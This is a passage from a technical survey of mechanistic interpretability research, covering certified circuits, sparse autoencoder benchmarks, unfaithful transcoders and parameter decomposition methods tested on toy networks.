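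They ran this on four sets of images, searching for circuits by removing components one at a time and keeping each removal that passed the check. All the circuits found with proofs stayed within the tolerance across the whole region, compared with between 9.5% and 46.5% of those found by checking only sampled inputs, depending on the image set. The circuits found with proofs were slightly larger. In the network that reads handwritten digits, they averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6 for those found with sampled inputs. On the CIFAR-10 image set, a search took about 50 minutes with proofs and a quarter of a second without them.

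A second guarantee, patching robustness, keeps the input fixed and lets the components outside the circuit take any values they could have over a region. Circuits found by setting the outside components to zero or to their averages met this standard in only 33% to 63% of cases. The low figures on both tests show how often a circuit that passes the tests used in ordinary circuit discovery fails when the input or the outside components change slightly.

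In the toy network, which circuits pass depends on the outside values this guarantee allows. If they all come from one other input, the duplicates outside the circuit still cancel, and all 16 circuits pass. If v2 can come from one input and v3 from another, the duplicates no longer cancel, and only two circuits pass, the one with v1 to v5 and the one with v1 to v6. Hadad and colleagues prove that when the guarantee allows such mixtures, and the region for the outside values includes the region for the inputs, adding components can never break a certified circuit. Removing components one at a time then always ends at a circuit with no smaller certified circuit inside it.

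A network may still have several such circuits. Suppose it adds three components, each of which varies between 0 and 0.4, and the tolerance is 0.5. Leaving out one component shifts the output by at most 0.4, which is within the tolerance, but leaving out two can shift it by 0.8. Each of the three pairs of components is therefore a certified circuit, and none contains a smaller certified circuit.

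The proofs also hold only for the region, tolerance and set of components that the investigator chooses beforehand. The components were neurons for the digits and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors that a network slides across an image) for the other three image sets. The proofs do not establish that these are the units the network computes with, or what any of them does. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

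### The price of choosing the parts freely

The advantage of fixing the components in advance is that everyone knows where they are in the original network. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that researchers gradually give up this link as they choose the components more freely.

At the strict end of Gauderis and colleagues' scale, the parts are the network's own, such as its attention heads. Each part has a known location, but a computation spread over several heads cannot count as one unit. Transcoders allow more freedom. Each replaces one component and must match its function, so the replacement still corresponds to the original component by component, but it cannot capture regularities that span several components. They see the match in attribution graphs like Circuit Tracer's as covering only the model's overall output.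 A unit can then combine computation from many layers, but an original component may have no counterpart among the new parts. To tie a claim to one place in the original, the investigator needs a further fact, such as the additive form of the residual stream. At the other end of the scale, researchers train a new model to be readable from the start, so there is no original network to explain.

This classification of methods does not measure how much is lost at each step. It does identify a real dilemma for unit recovery, since researchers abandoned neurons and heads for being poor units.

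Gauderis and colleagues choose among decompositions by favouring the shortest description that is faithful enough. In their example, a linear classifier of animals and colours, they count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection. Describing the classifier as a single block takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into parts that share a hidden layer reduces this to 1,824, and cutting an unneeded connection reduces it to 1,744. If the faithfulness condition concerns only outputs, the shortest account of the toy network is v1, which is wrong about ablations. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also define a stricter condition, under which an explanation must contain enough detail to rebuild every component it covers. A complete account of the toy network would then have to cover v2 to v5 as well.

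### Whether one right answer is needed

Someone who only wants to predict a network's outputs may reasonably not care which of 16 circuits is the right one, as long as the circuits agree on the inputs that matter. But that agreement may not extend far beyond the inputs tested. In the XOR network trained without noise, circuits that were indistinguishable on the four original inputs behaved very differently on inputs away from those four.

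The toy circuits give the same output for every input but imply different effects of damage. An engineer who believed that v1 was the whole mechanism would expect to delete v2 safely, but the resulting network would output x1 ⊕ x2. Predicting equally well is therefore a sufficient standard only if the predictions include the effects of any changes people intend to make. If two explanations pass even that test, choosing between them makes no practical difference, and the remaining difference may only be the choice between OR and NOR.

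A similar question arises when scientists use a trained model to learn about nature. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that accurate predictions, even with a perfect account of the model, cannot justify claims about how the phenomenon works. Those claims need other evidence, such as experiments on the phenomenon. Their argument concerns how a model relates to the world, so it applies only by analogy to how an explanation relates to a model. Researchers studying a neural network are better placed than most scientists, because they can record every activation and repeat any intervention.

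They can, for instance, require an explanation to match the network's intermediate states as well as its outputs. Gauderis and colleagues define explanatory faithfulness as a close match between the steps of the explanation and the activations at each layer. This requirement excludes some explanations. A's hidden units and B's hold different values on inputs such as 3 and 5, so a direct comparison rules B out. The single input x = 3 distinguishes the two pairs of ReLU neurons.

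How much it narrows depends on how the investigator compares the states. Explanations are rarely stated in the network's own coordinates, so the investigator needs a map from activations to the steps of the explanation. If the map can be any linear one, B matches A again. If it can be any function, the map can perform the computation itself. For example, it could compute x1 times x2 from A's hidden units and so appear to confirm an explanation in which the network multiplies. Gauderis and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that any algorithm can be mapped onto any network if we don't assume that networks represent things linearly.

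Even an exact match at every layer can miss the mechanism, because matching shows which values are present but not which of them the network goes on to use. In a toy network with a planted computation, v2 and v3 always hold the same value, and a later unit reads only one of them. No record of activations will show which one it reads, but changing v2 alone will.

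## Sparse dictionaries tested against planted features, random baselines and retraining

Researchers use most sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models, where they can't see what each component holds as they can in a toy network. They therefore test SAEs indirectly. They train SAEs on artificial activations whose features they chose, compare them with partly random dictionaries, and retrain them to see whether the same latents reappear.

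### Planted features in artificial activations

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Each feature is a random direction, and each activation is the sum of the features present, about 20 at a time. In one version, every feature appears on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, frequencies range from about 6% down to about 3 in a million, which is closer to the long tail that researchers see in language models. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the true values, which nobody would know for a real model.

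The four designs tested differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own, which concentrates common features in that part.

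| Design | Features found, equal frequencies | Features found, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the data contained enough information to determine the features, so the other three designs did not fail for lack of information. Those three still explained about 67% of the variance. With varied frequencies, all four designs explained about 71%.

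A rough calculation shows how wrong directions can explain so much of the variance. For any vector in 100 dimensions, the nearest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.33 with it. Subtracting the part of the vector along that direction removes 0.33², or about 11%, of its squared length. If each remainder behaves like a fresh random vector, 20 such steps leave 0.89²⁰, or about a tenth, of the original squared length. A random dictionary could therefore explain around 90% of the variance if an algorithm chose the latents one at a time. An ordinary SAE chooses them all at once, which is harder, but 71% is still not a demanding score here.

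When feature frequencies varied, the SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features. In the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. Weighting features by how often they appear would therefore make TopK look nearly perfect and the others mediocre. The unweighted count is more relevant to someone searching for a rare feature.

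Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to its strict limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this explanation separately.

### Features with structure

The planted features in that experiment appear independently of one another, which is unlikely in a real network. SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, adds dependencies between features. It places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and arranges 10,880 of them in trees. A feature in a tree can appear only if its parent does, just as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog, and features with the same parent exclude each other. Some features also tend to occur together. About 34 features are present at a time.

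They trained five designs with 4,096 latents each and scored the latents by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. Matryoshka SAEs did best, averaging about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Linear classifiers trained with labels for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974.

The classifiers could read these features linearly from the activations, so missing information does not explain the SAEs' lower score. But the comparison is uneven, because the classifiers were trained with labels, while the SAEs had no labels and only one latent for every four features. The shortage of latents rewards mixing several features in one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this, but argue that avoiding such mixtures is the problem designers need to solve.

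Another design, Matching Pursuit, had the best reconstruction but recovered features poorly. It picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution and repeats the process on what is left, much like the calculation above. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, the other designs explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, even as its MCC and F1 fell, because it used accidental overlaps between directions to improve its reconstructions.

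Making features occur together more often also raised explained variance, but it slightly lowered F1. This fits the earlier two-feature example, in which a wrong dictionary was sparser than the true one when both features usually appeared together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat the benchmark as a minimum standard. Its features are linear directions by construction, so a design that fails on it should be unlikely to work on a language model. This argument assumes that the artificial data are no harder than real activations in other ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right settings for the number of features, their correlations or their overlap.

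The ranking of designs is also unsettled. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and measured the average cosine between true and learned features. With 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. Matryoshka had come first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment. The two groups used different measures and training settings, and either difference could explain the reversal. In both experiments, explained variance was a poor guide to how many features an SAE had found.

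### Dictionaries with random parts

For language models, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well a dictionary could score if training had little chance to find any true features. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 and 131,072 latents, and made three restricted versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
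- A soft-frozen decoder may move each direction, but only within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start.
- A frozen encoder keeps random weights, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

Besides explained variance, they used three tests. In one, a language model describes a latent from text that activates it, and a second model uses the description to predict which other passages will activate it. Another, sparse probing, picks the single latent that best distinguishes a concept, such as a profession or a language, and measures how accurately that latent classifies new examples.

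The editing test, called RAVEL, replaces some of the latents for a word such as "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo" and lets the model continue. After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language its people speak. The score averages two parts, one for changing the intended attribute and one for leaving the others unchanged.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents, averaged over three training runs, at layer 12 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama.

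| Dictionary | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: explained variance | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

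According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but the baseline figure given for each test is from whichever baseline did best. On Gemma, the probing figure of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. Across all the layers and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs of each, a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real.

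The scores also need to be compared with a baseline. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, so on Gemma the trained SAE beats chance by 0.221 and the frozen decoder beats it by 0.192. On the editing test, an edit that changed nothing would also score about 0.5, because it would fail the first part completely and pass the second completely. Relative to that baseline, the frozen decoder loses about three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage in editing.

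On Llama, the editing test barely distinguishes trained dictionaries from frozen ones, and close scores reflect the test's weakness more than any similarity between the dictionaries. One frozen JumpReLU dictionary explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for its fully trained counterpart.

The baselines also differ in which parts they leave untrained. Probing depends only on when a latent is active. With a frozen decoder, a trained encoder still determines that, so the good probing score partly reflects training. The frozen encoder is the better control for this test. On Gemma it scored 0.638, well above chance even though its latents respond to random projections. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by accident.

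Descriptions of latents scored 0.88 on average for the soft-frozen BatchTopK dictionary and 0.90 for the trained one, but both had trained encoders. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. This weaker result still shows that a few convincing descriptions are not evidence of learned features.

### How much the soft-frozen baseline can learn

Korznikov and colleagues rely most on the soft-frozen decoder because its scores are the closest to the trained SAE's. They calculate that an arbitrary feature in Gemma has a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any random starting direction, and conclude that the dictionary cannot have learned meaningful directions.

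The calculation is right about directions that match a feature closely, but a latent can carry a feature without matching it that closely. Let r be a latent's random start and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The constraint allows

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose u freely. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a given feature f is almost perpendicular to r, so the latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it. The nearest of 73,728 purely random directions would typically reach only about 0.09.

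Several latents can do better together. Suppose that m of them each put 0.6 of their length into f, and that their random starts are perpendicular. If they are active at equal strength, the parts along f add up to 0.6m, while the random parts add up to only 0.8√m. The cosine of the sum with f is then

0.6m / √(0.36m² + 0.64m),

which is 0.83 for four latents. A dictionary with 160 active latents has room for such groups. Its individual latents would still fail a test for one-to-one recovery, but the dictionary would not be random in the sense that the comparison needs.

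Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the constraint, and the results fit this reading. The last row of the table shows their frozen decoder with the same kind of random start.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
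| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

They take the stable editing scores from 0.80 to 0.95 as a sign that the test is insensitive to learned directions. But removing the last 0.31 of learned length lowers both editing scores and explained variance more than all the earlier tightening did, so a small learned part seems to account for much of the performance on both. Probing scores do not fall when the directions are frozen, which is expected because probing never uses them.

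The fully frozen baselines are therefore the stronger evidence, and they support a narrower conclusion than the one in the abstract. An SAE can have high probing scores and readable descriptions without learned directions, but editing on Gemma clearly works better with them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs.

They also observed that ordinary SAEs stay close to their random starts early in training. When one JumpReLU SAE was 5% of the way through training, its explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its decoder directions had changed little. Reconstruction evidently improved mostly before the decoder directions did most of their moving.

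### Whether the benchmarks track recovery

Random baselines may score well on a test because the test is flawed. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard collection, which also supplied the probing and editing tests above. He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data, made artificial versions of three of the evaluations, and checked whether SAEs with a higher MCC scored higher.

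Two of the three switch latents off. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, for example because every doctor in its training data was a man. SCR then switches off the latents most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents that matter most for one class and measures how much more that class's classifier degrades than the others.

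The table gives rank correlations with MCC. The last column is a control that uses rarer features, which the SAEs were probably too small to hold, so its correlations should be near zero.

| Test | Latents used | Correlation, features the SAE could hold | Correlation, rarer features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
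| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | none run |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | none run |

Chanin also built a perfect dictionary, whose directions are the first 4,096 true features and whose encoder returns their exact strengths. It scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR with 10 latents, so a higher SCR score does not necessarily mean a better dictionary. This may be because a perfect dictionary has only one latent for the unwanted attribute, so a test that switches off ten must also switch off nine others.

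At the other extreme, he made three degraded copies of a trained JumpReLU SAE. The first has random weights, and the second has random weights with thresholds that keep about 25 latents active. The third has its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, so a latent may detect one feature and write another.

The shuffled copy shows that neither MCC nor sparse probing checks whether each latent writes the feature it detects. MCC compares the set of directions with the set of features, and shuffling leaves the set of directions unchanged. Sparse probing depends only on when latents are active, which shuffling also leaves unchanged. A dictionary could therefore keep a high score on both while its reconstructions became useless.

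Chanin measured how much the scores vary by chance on real language models. Five runs of TPP with 50 latents on the same SAE had a standard deviation of 23% of the average score. Over 1.5 billion tokens of SAE training, both SCR and TPP with 500 latents declined, as if training had made the SAEs worse.

Sparse probing did better, but it still can't reliably detect small differences. Chanin estimates that when probing uses one latent, the scores of two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the gap to be reliable. In Korznikov and colleagues' Gemma results, the trained SAE led the frozen decoder by 0.029. Their figures are averages over three runs, so his threshold does not apply directly, but the comparison suggests that the two seem to match partly because the test is coarse. The most reliable evaluation he found was a version of probing that used 113 datasets instead of five.

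The two studies are compatible because a test can rank dictionaries without showing how much each one recovers. Sparse probing can roughly rank trained SAEs by how well they recover features, even though dictionaries with random parts also score well on it. Chanin could not compare the description and editing tests with true features, because the description test needs natural text and the editing test needs a language model to edit.

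### Training again with more data

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, possibly because the SAEs had not seen enough data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted shared latents by Paulo and Belrose's rule. The last column shows the results without the rule's requirement that both cosines reach 0.7.

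| Language model and SAE design | Shared, 5M tokens | Shared, 25M | Shared, 50M | Same partner in both matchings, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% | 84.7% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% | 79.9% |
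| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 69.4% |

More data increased the overlap in every case, but good reconstruction took far less data. On Gemma, BatchTopK SAEs recovered about 98% of the loss after 5 million tokens and about 99% after 500 million. An SAE could therefore behave almost like the reference while sharing about one latent in fifty with it. Scores for readable descriptions did not rise steadily with more data.

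The last column shows why agreement on a partner is a weak standard. In one pair from the ReLU SAEs on Gemma, the latent from the small run responded to medical words, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with cosines above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives.

These figures come from comparing a small run with a large one, so they do not show whether two runs on 500 million tokens would agree. Part of the trend may exist simply because a run on 50 million tokens is more like the reference than a run on 5 million is.

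The runs may also have started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched latents occupy the same position in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). This would be very unlikely if the dictionaries, which have at least 16,000 latents each, had unrelated starts. If two latents each keep a cosine of 0.8 with the same starting vector and otherwise move in unrelated directions, their cosine with each other is still 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A shared start could therefore produce many matches that the data did not determine, and independent starts would probably give lower figures.

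Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on all of it and one trained on a fixed fraction converge to the same latents, apart from their order. The proof assumes that both runs approach the best possible solution, and that every best solution has the same encoder and decoder directions. The second assumption takes for granted most of the reproducibility in question. The theorem also doesn't establish that the shared solution is the true one.

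Low agreement between seeds may matter less than it seems. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and co-workers found in 2026 that latents that change between seeds contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that recur. On that account, retraining recovers the same region of activation space but with different axes. The low agreement would then be a problem for naming or editing a single latent, but not for work that needs only the region.

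### From activations to computation

All these tests concern how activations at one place in a network break down into directions. The planted experiments don't use a network. A random generator decides which features are present, the SAE receives their sum, and no later layer uses the result. Chanin's perfect dictionary correctly identifies every feature it covers and when each appears, but there is no later computation for it to explain.

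On language models, the editing test comes closest to testing computation because the model keeps running after the change. If swapping some latents makes the model place Paris in Japan, those latents carry information that later layers use. But the original layers still do all the computation that turns that information into an answer, as they do when researchers put an SAE's reconstruction into the model and measure the loss.

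A transcoder's errors, by contrast, would be errors in approximating a computation. Korznikov and colleagues note that researchers could freeze parts of a transcoder in the same way, but they have not tried it and do not claim that the gaps they measured would also appear in transcoders.

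## Tests with planted computations

A transcoder that reproduces a layer's output may compute it differently from the layer. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody knows the layer's calculation step by step. Researchers can check it in small networks whose computation they wrote themselves or can work out from the weights.

### A transcoder that memorises one input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, starts with a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

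|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

If xᵢ is −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network's inputs and outputs easily learns the right solution, with one latent for each neuron.

Olah then changes the transcoder's training data but leaves the network alone. On some share of the inputs, 5% in one experiment, x is always the same point p, which has a 1 in its first three places and a 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learns an extra latent, which adds

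p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. This latent activates on p and writes p. The latents for the first three numbers shift so that they no longer activate on p. Nothing in the network responds specially to p, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network did not.

A hand-built version shows that the sparsity penalty favors this. It uses only the first three numbers, none of them negative. One latent is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and has output vector (1, 1, 1). The other three are ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) and ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂).

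| Input | Network's output | Memorising transcoder's output | Active latents, one per neuron | Active latents, memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The memorising version uses two fewer active latents every time p appears. Its total saving therefore grows with the frequency of p multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty, and Olah found that this product controlled whether memorising latents formed. The memorising version gives wrong answers on inputs such as (1, 1, 0), but these are rare if most numbers are zero. A trained transcoder would make a less extreme trade-off than this exaggerated example, but its errors would also fall mostly on inputs that contribute little to the average.

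Olah's remedy uses the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, the network's Jacobian for the first three numbers has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. In the hand-built transcoder's Jacobian, all nine entries are 1, because every output comes from the memorising latent, which reads all three inputs. The network and the transcoder give the same outputs at p, but the squared differences between their Jacobians add up to 6.

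Jacobian matching adds this quantity, ‖J_network − J_transcoder‖², to the training loss. Calculating whole Jacobians would take a great deal of compute, so Olah multiplies both by random vectors and penalises the difference between the results, which is equivalent on average. In the toy model this removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated.

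For a layer of ReLUs, the Jacobian at a given input is a sum over the active neurons, and each neuron contributes the product of its output and input weights. Reordering or rescaling the neurons does not change the sum, so these harmless differences do not affect the comparison. Some real differences do not affect it either. For example, networks A and B both have a derivative of 1 with respect to each input, so matching Jacobians from input to output could not distinguish them.

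Olah describes two further problems. First, a transcoder can imitate a steep derivative with a latent that has large weights and a very negative bias, so the latent is barely active and incurs little penalty. Second, in a network with superposition, the neurons that carry one feature also carry parts of others, which leaves many small entries in the Jacobian that an explanation should not have to reproduce. He therefore doesn't expect a perfect match to be the right goal for real models, and he presents the note as preliminary.

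### A two-step circuit flattened into one step

The memorising transcoder gives wrong outputs on some inputs, so a thorough behavioural test would expose it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a failure that such a test can miss. The target is a small Boolean network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with 1 for true and −1 for false. Its first layer has four neurons:

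e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same holds for g and h with c and d. The second layer has one neuron,

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The researchers set these weights by hand, so there is no doubt that the network works in two steps.

They trained a cross-layer transcoder on this network, and it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs. But when the sparsity pressure was strong enough, none of its second-layer latents became active. Instead, first-layer latents wrote the second layer's output directly, as this design allows, and four of them worked as a lookup table for the four inputs that make the whole expression true.

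One such latent could be ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3). It is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 on the other 15 inputs. When active, it writes 1 to e, g and i all at once. A graph drawn from this transcoder would have arrows from the inputs to e, g and i, but none from e or g to i.

The missing arrows lead to a wrong prediction. Setting e to zero between the two layers lowers i from 1 to 0 in the real network, because e + g − 1 is now 0. The transcoder predicts that i stays at 1, because the first-layer latent has already written i.

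The lookup table matches the network on all 16 Boolean inputs but can differ from it on others. For example, when a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network computes e = 2 and so i = 1, but four lookup latents of the kind above all stay at zero, so the table gives i = 0.

The incentive comes from the way the training loss counts latents. When the answer is true, an account that keeps both steps can use three latents, one for each pair that differs and one for the second layer. The lookup table needs only one. If the penalty only counts active latents, writing to an extra layer doesn't increase it. Some penalties also depend on how strongly a latent writes, but they measure the length of all its output vectors joined together. Writing with strength 1 to one layer gives a length of 1, to two layers √2 (about 1.41), and to ten layers about 3.16. Doing more of the work in early latents therefore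 adds little to the penalty.

A per-layer transcoder cannot use this shortcut because its latents write only to their own layer. It also reconstructed the same network's outputs perfectly, but it had to use latents in the second layer.

Letting a latent write to many layers is useful because successive layers in a language model sometimes strengthen the same feature, and a single latent can then replace a chain of near copies. In the Boolean network, though, the second layer computes i from e and g, which are different quantities from i. The training loss does not distinguish this case from the harmless one.

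The paper reports preliminary evidence of the same problem in language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour. When the correct circuit is not known, such a disagreement shows that at least one account is misleading, but not which one.

### Losses for taking the weights apart

A transcoder learns new weights, whereas the pieces of a parameter decomposition must add up to the existing ones. This constraint rules out some shortcuts. The first layer of the Boolean network has no weights that write to i, so if one piece wrote to i, other pieces would have to cancel it, and removing only some of these pieces would change the output.

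The method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), starts with a number of candidate pieces P₁, …, P_C, each the size of the entire network. Training combines three losses, calculated in four steps:

1. Add up all the pieces and penalise the squared difference from the network's parameters. This is the faithfulness loss.
2. Run the network on an input, and use the gradient of its output with respect to the weights to estimate how much each piece contributed.
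3. Keep the k pieces with the largest estimates, run the network with only their sum as its weights, and penalise any difference from the original output. This is the minimality loss.
4. Penalise the complexity of the pieces that were kept. This is the simplicity loss.

In the last step, the loss adds up |λ|ᵖ over all the singular values λ, with p between 0 and 1. A matrix has one non-zero singular value for each independent direction it uses. If p is one half, a single value of 4 gives a penalty of 2, while four values of 1 give a penalty of 4. The penalty is therefore lower for pieces that use few directions in few layers.

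Even with these losses, the pieces that step 3 keeps might produce the right output by a different computation, so in some experiments the researchers also trained some hidden activations to match.

APD has practical weaknesses too. The user has to choose k, the number of pieces that an input needs, which is unknown for most networks. The gradient describes the effect of small changes to the weights, so it can be a poor estimate of the effect of removing a piece entirely. Storing many pieces, each as large as the network, also takes a lot of memory.

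Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) was designed to avoid all of these problems. As *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* explains, it splits each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces UVᵀ and trains small networks to predict the causal importance of each piece on each input, a number g between 0 and 1. It then picks a random number r between 0 and 1 for each piece and multiplies the piece by

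m = g + (1 − g)r.

A piece with g = 1 always stays whole. A piece with g = 0 can end up with any strength from 0 to 1, and a piece with g = 0.3 keeps at least 30% of its strength. The network must still produce the right output after this random weakening. With N as the number of parameters, the loss is

L = (1/N) Σ ‖W − ΣUVᵀ‖² + β₁R_all + β₂R_one + β₃ Σ gᵖ.

R_all is the error in the output when all the pieces are randomly weakened at once, and R_one is the average error when this is done one layer at a time. If every g were 1, both errors would depend only on how well the pieces add up, but the last term would be as large as possible. Setting every g to 0 would remove that term, but the random weakening would then damage the output. The aim of training is to find a set of pieces that lets most values of g be low without damaging the output.

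Each training step tries only a random sample of the possible combinations, so a combination that does great damage but rarely comes up may have little influence on training. This is one reason the later method by Bushnaq and colleagues searches for damaging combinations.

### What the decompositions found in toy networks

The simplest test network squeezes five numbers through two dimensions and rebuilds them:

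x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

If only xⱼ is non-zero, then Wx is xⱼ times the jth column of W, and the other columns have no effect. The researchers therefore expected one piece for each of W's five columns. Standard methods of splitting a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, would return at most two pieces, because W has only two rows.

The scores below compare the columns with the pieces. The cosine score is each column's highest cosine with any piece, averaged over all columns. The length ratio compares the best-matching piece's length with the column's, and should be 1.

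| Network | APD: cosine | APD: length ratio | SPD: cosine | SPD: length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 numbers in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 numbers in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Both methods found the right directions, but APD's pieces were too short. Although a high average cosine would not rule out surplus pieces, SPD shrank 15 of its 20 available pieces to almost nothing in the smaller network.

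A harder version has an identity matrix in the middle, which passes the two hidden numbers on unchanged. APD failed to find the expected mechanisms, but SPD found five pieces for W and two for the identity matrix. A transcoder with enough latents could keep splitting such a linear step more finely to increase sparsity, whereas in SPD additional pieces would make the sum wrong. The two pieces of the identity matrix are still not units in a strong sense, because many different pairs of rank-one matrices add up to it.

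Another network computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons. It receives 100 numbers and is trained to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each number xᵢ. It spreads each function over several neurons, and each neuron contributes to several functions. Both methods found one piece of the input matrix for each function, and each piece uses nearly the same neurons in nearly the same proportions as the original network does for that function.

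The APD researchers also tested these pieces by ablation. When they removed half of the pieces at random but kept those matched to the active inputs, the output usually changed little. When the removed half included the matched pieces, the error was much larger. Some pieces partly handled a second function, so the match was not perfectly one to one. The researchers got similar results when they spread the neurons over two layers, and SPD also handled a version with three.

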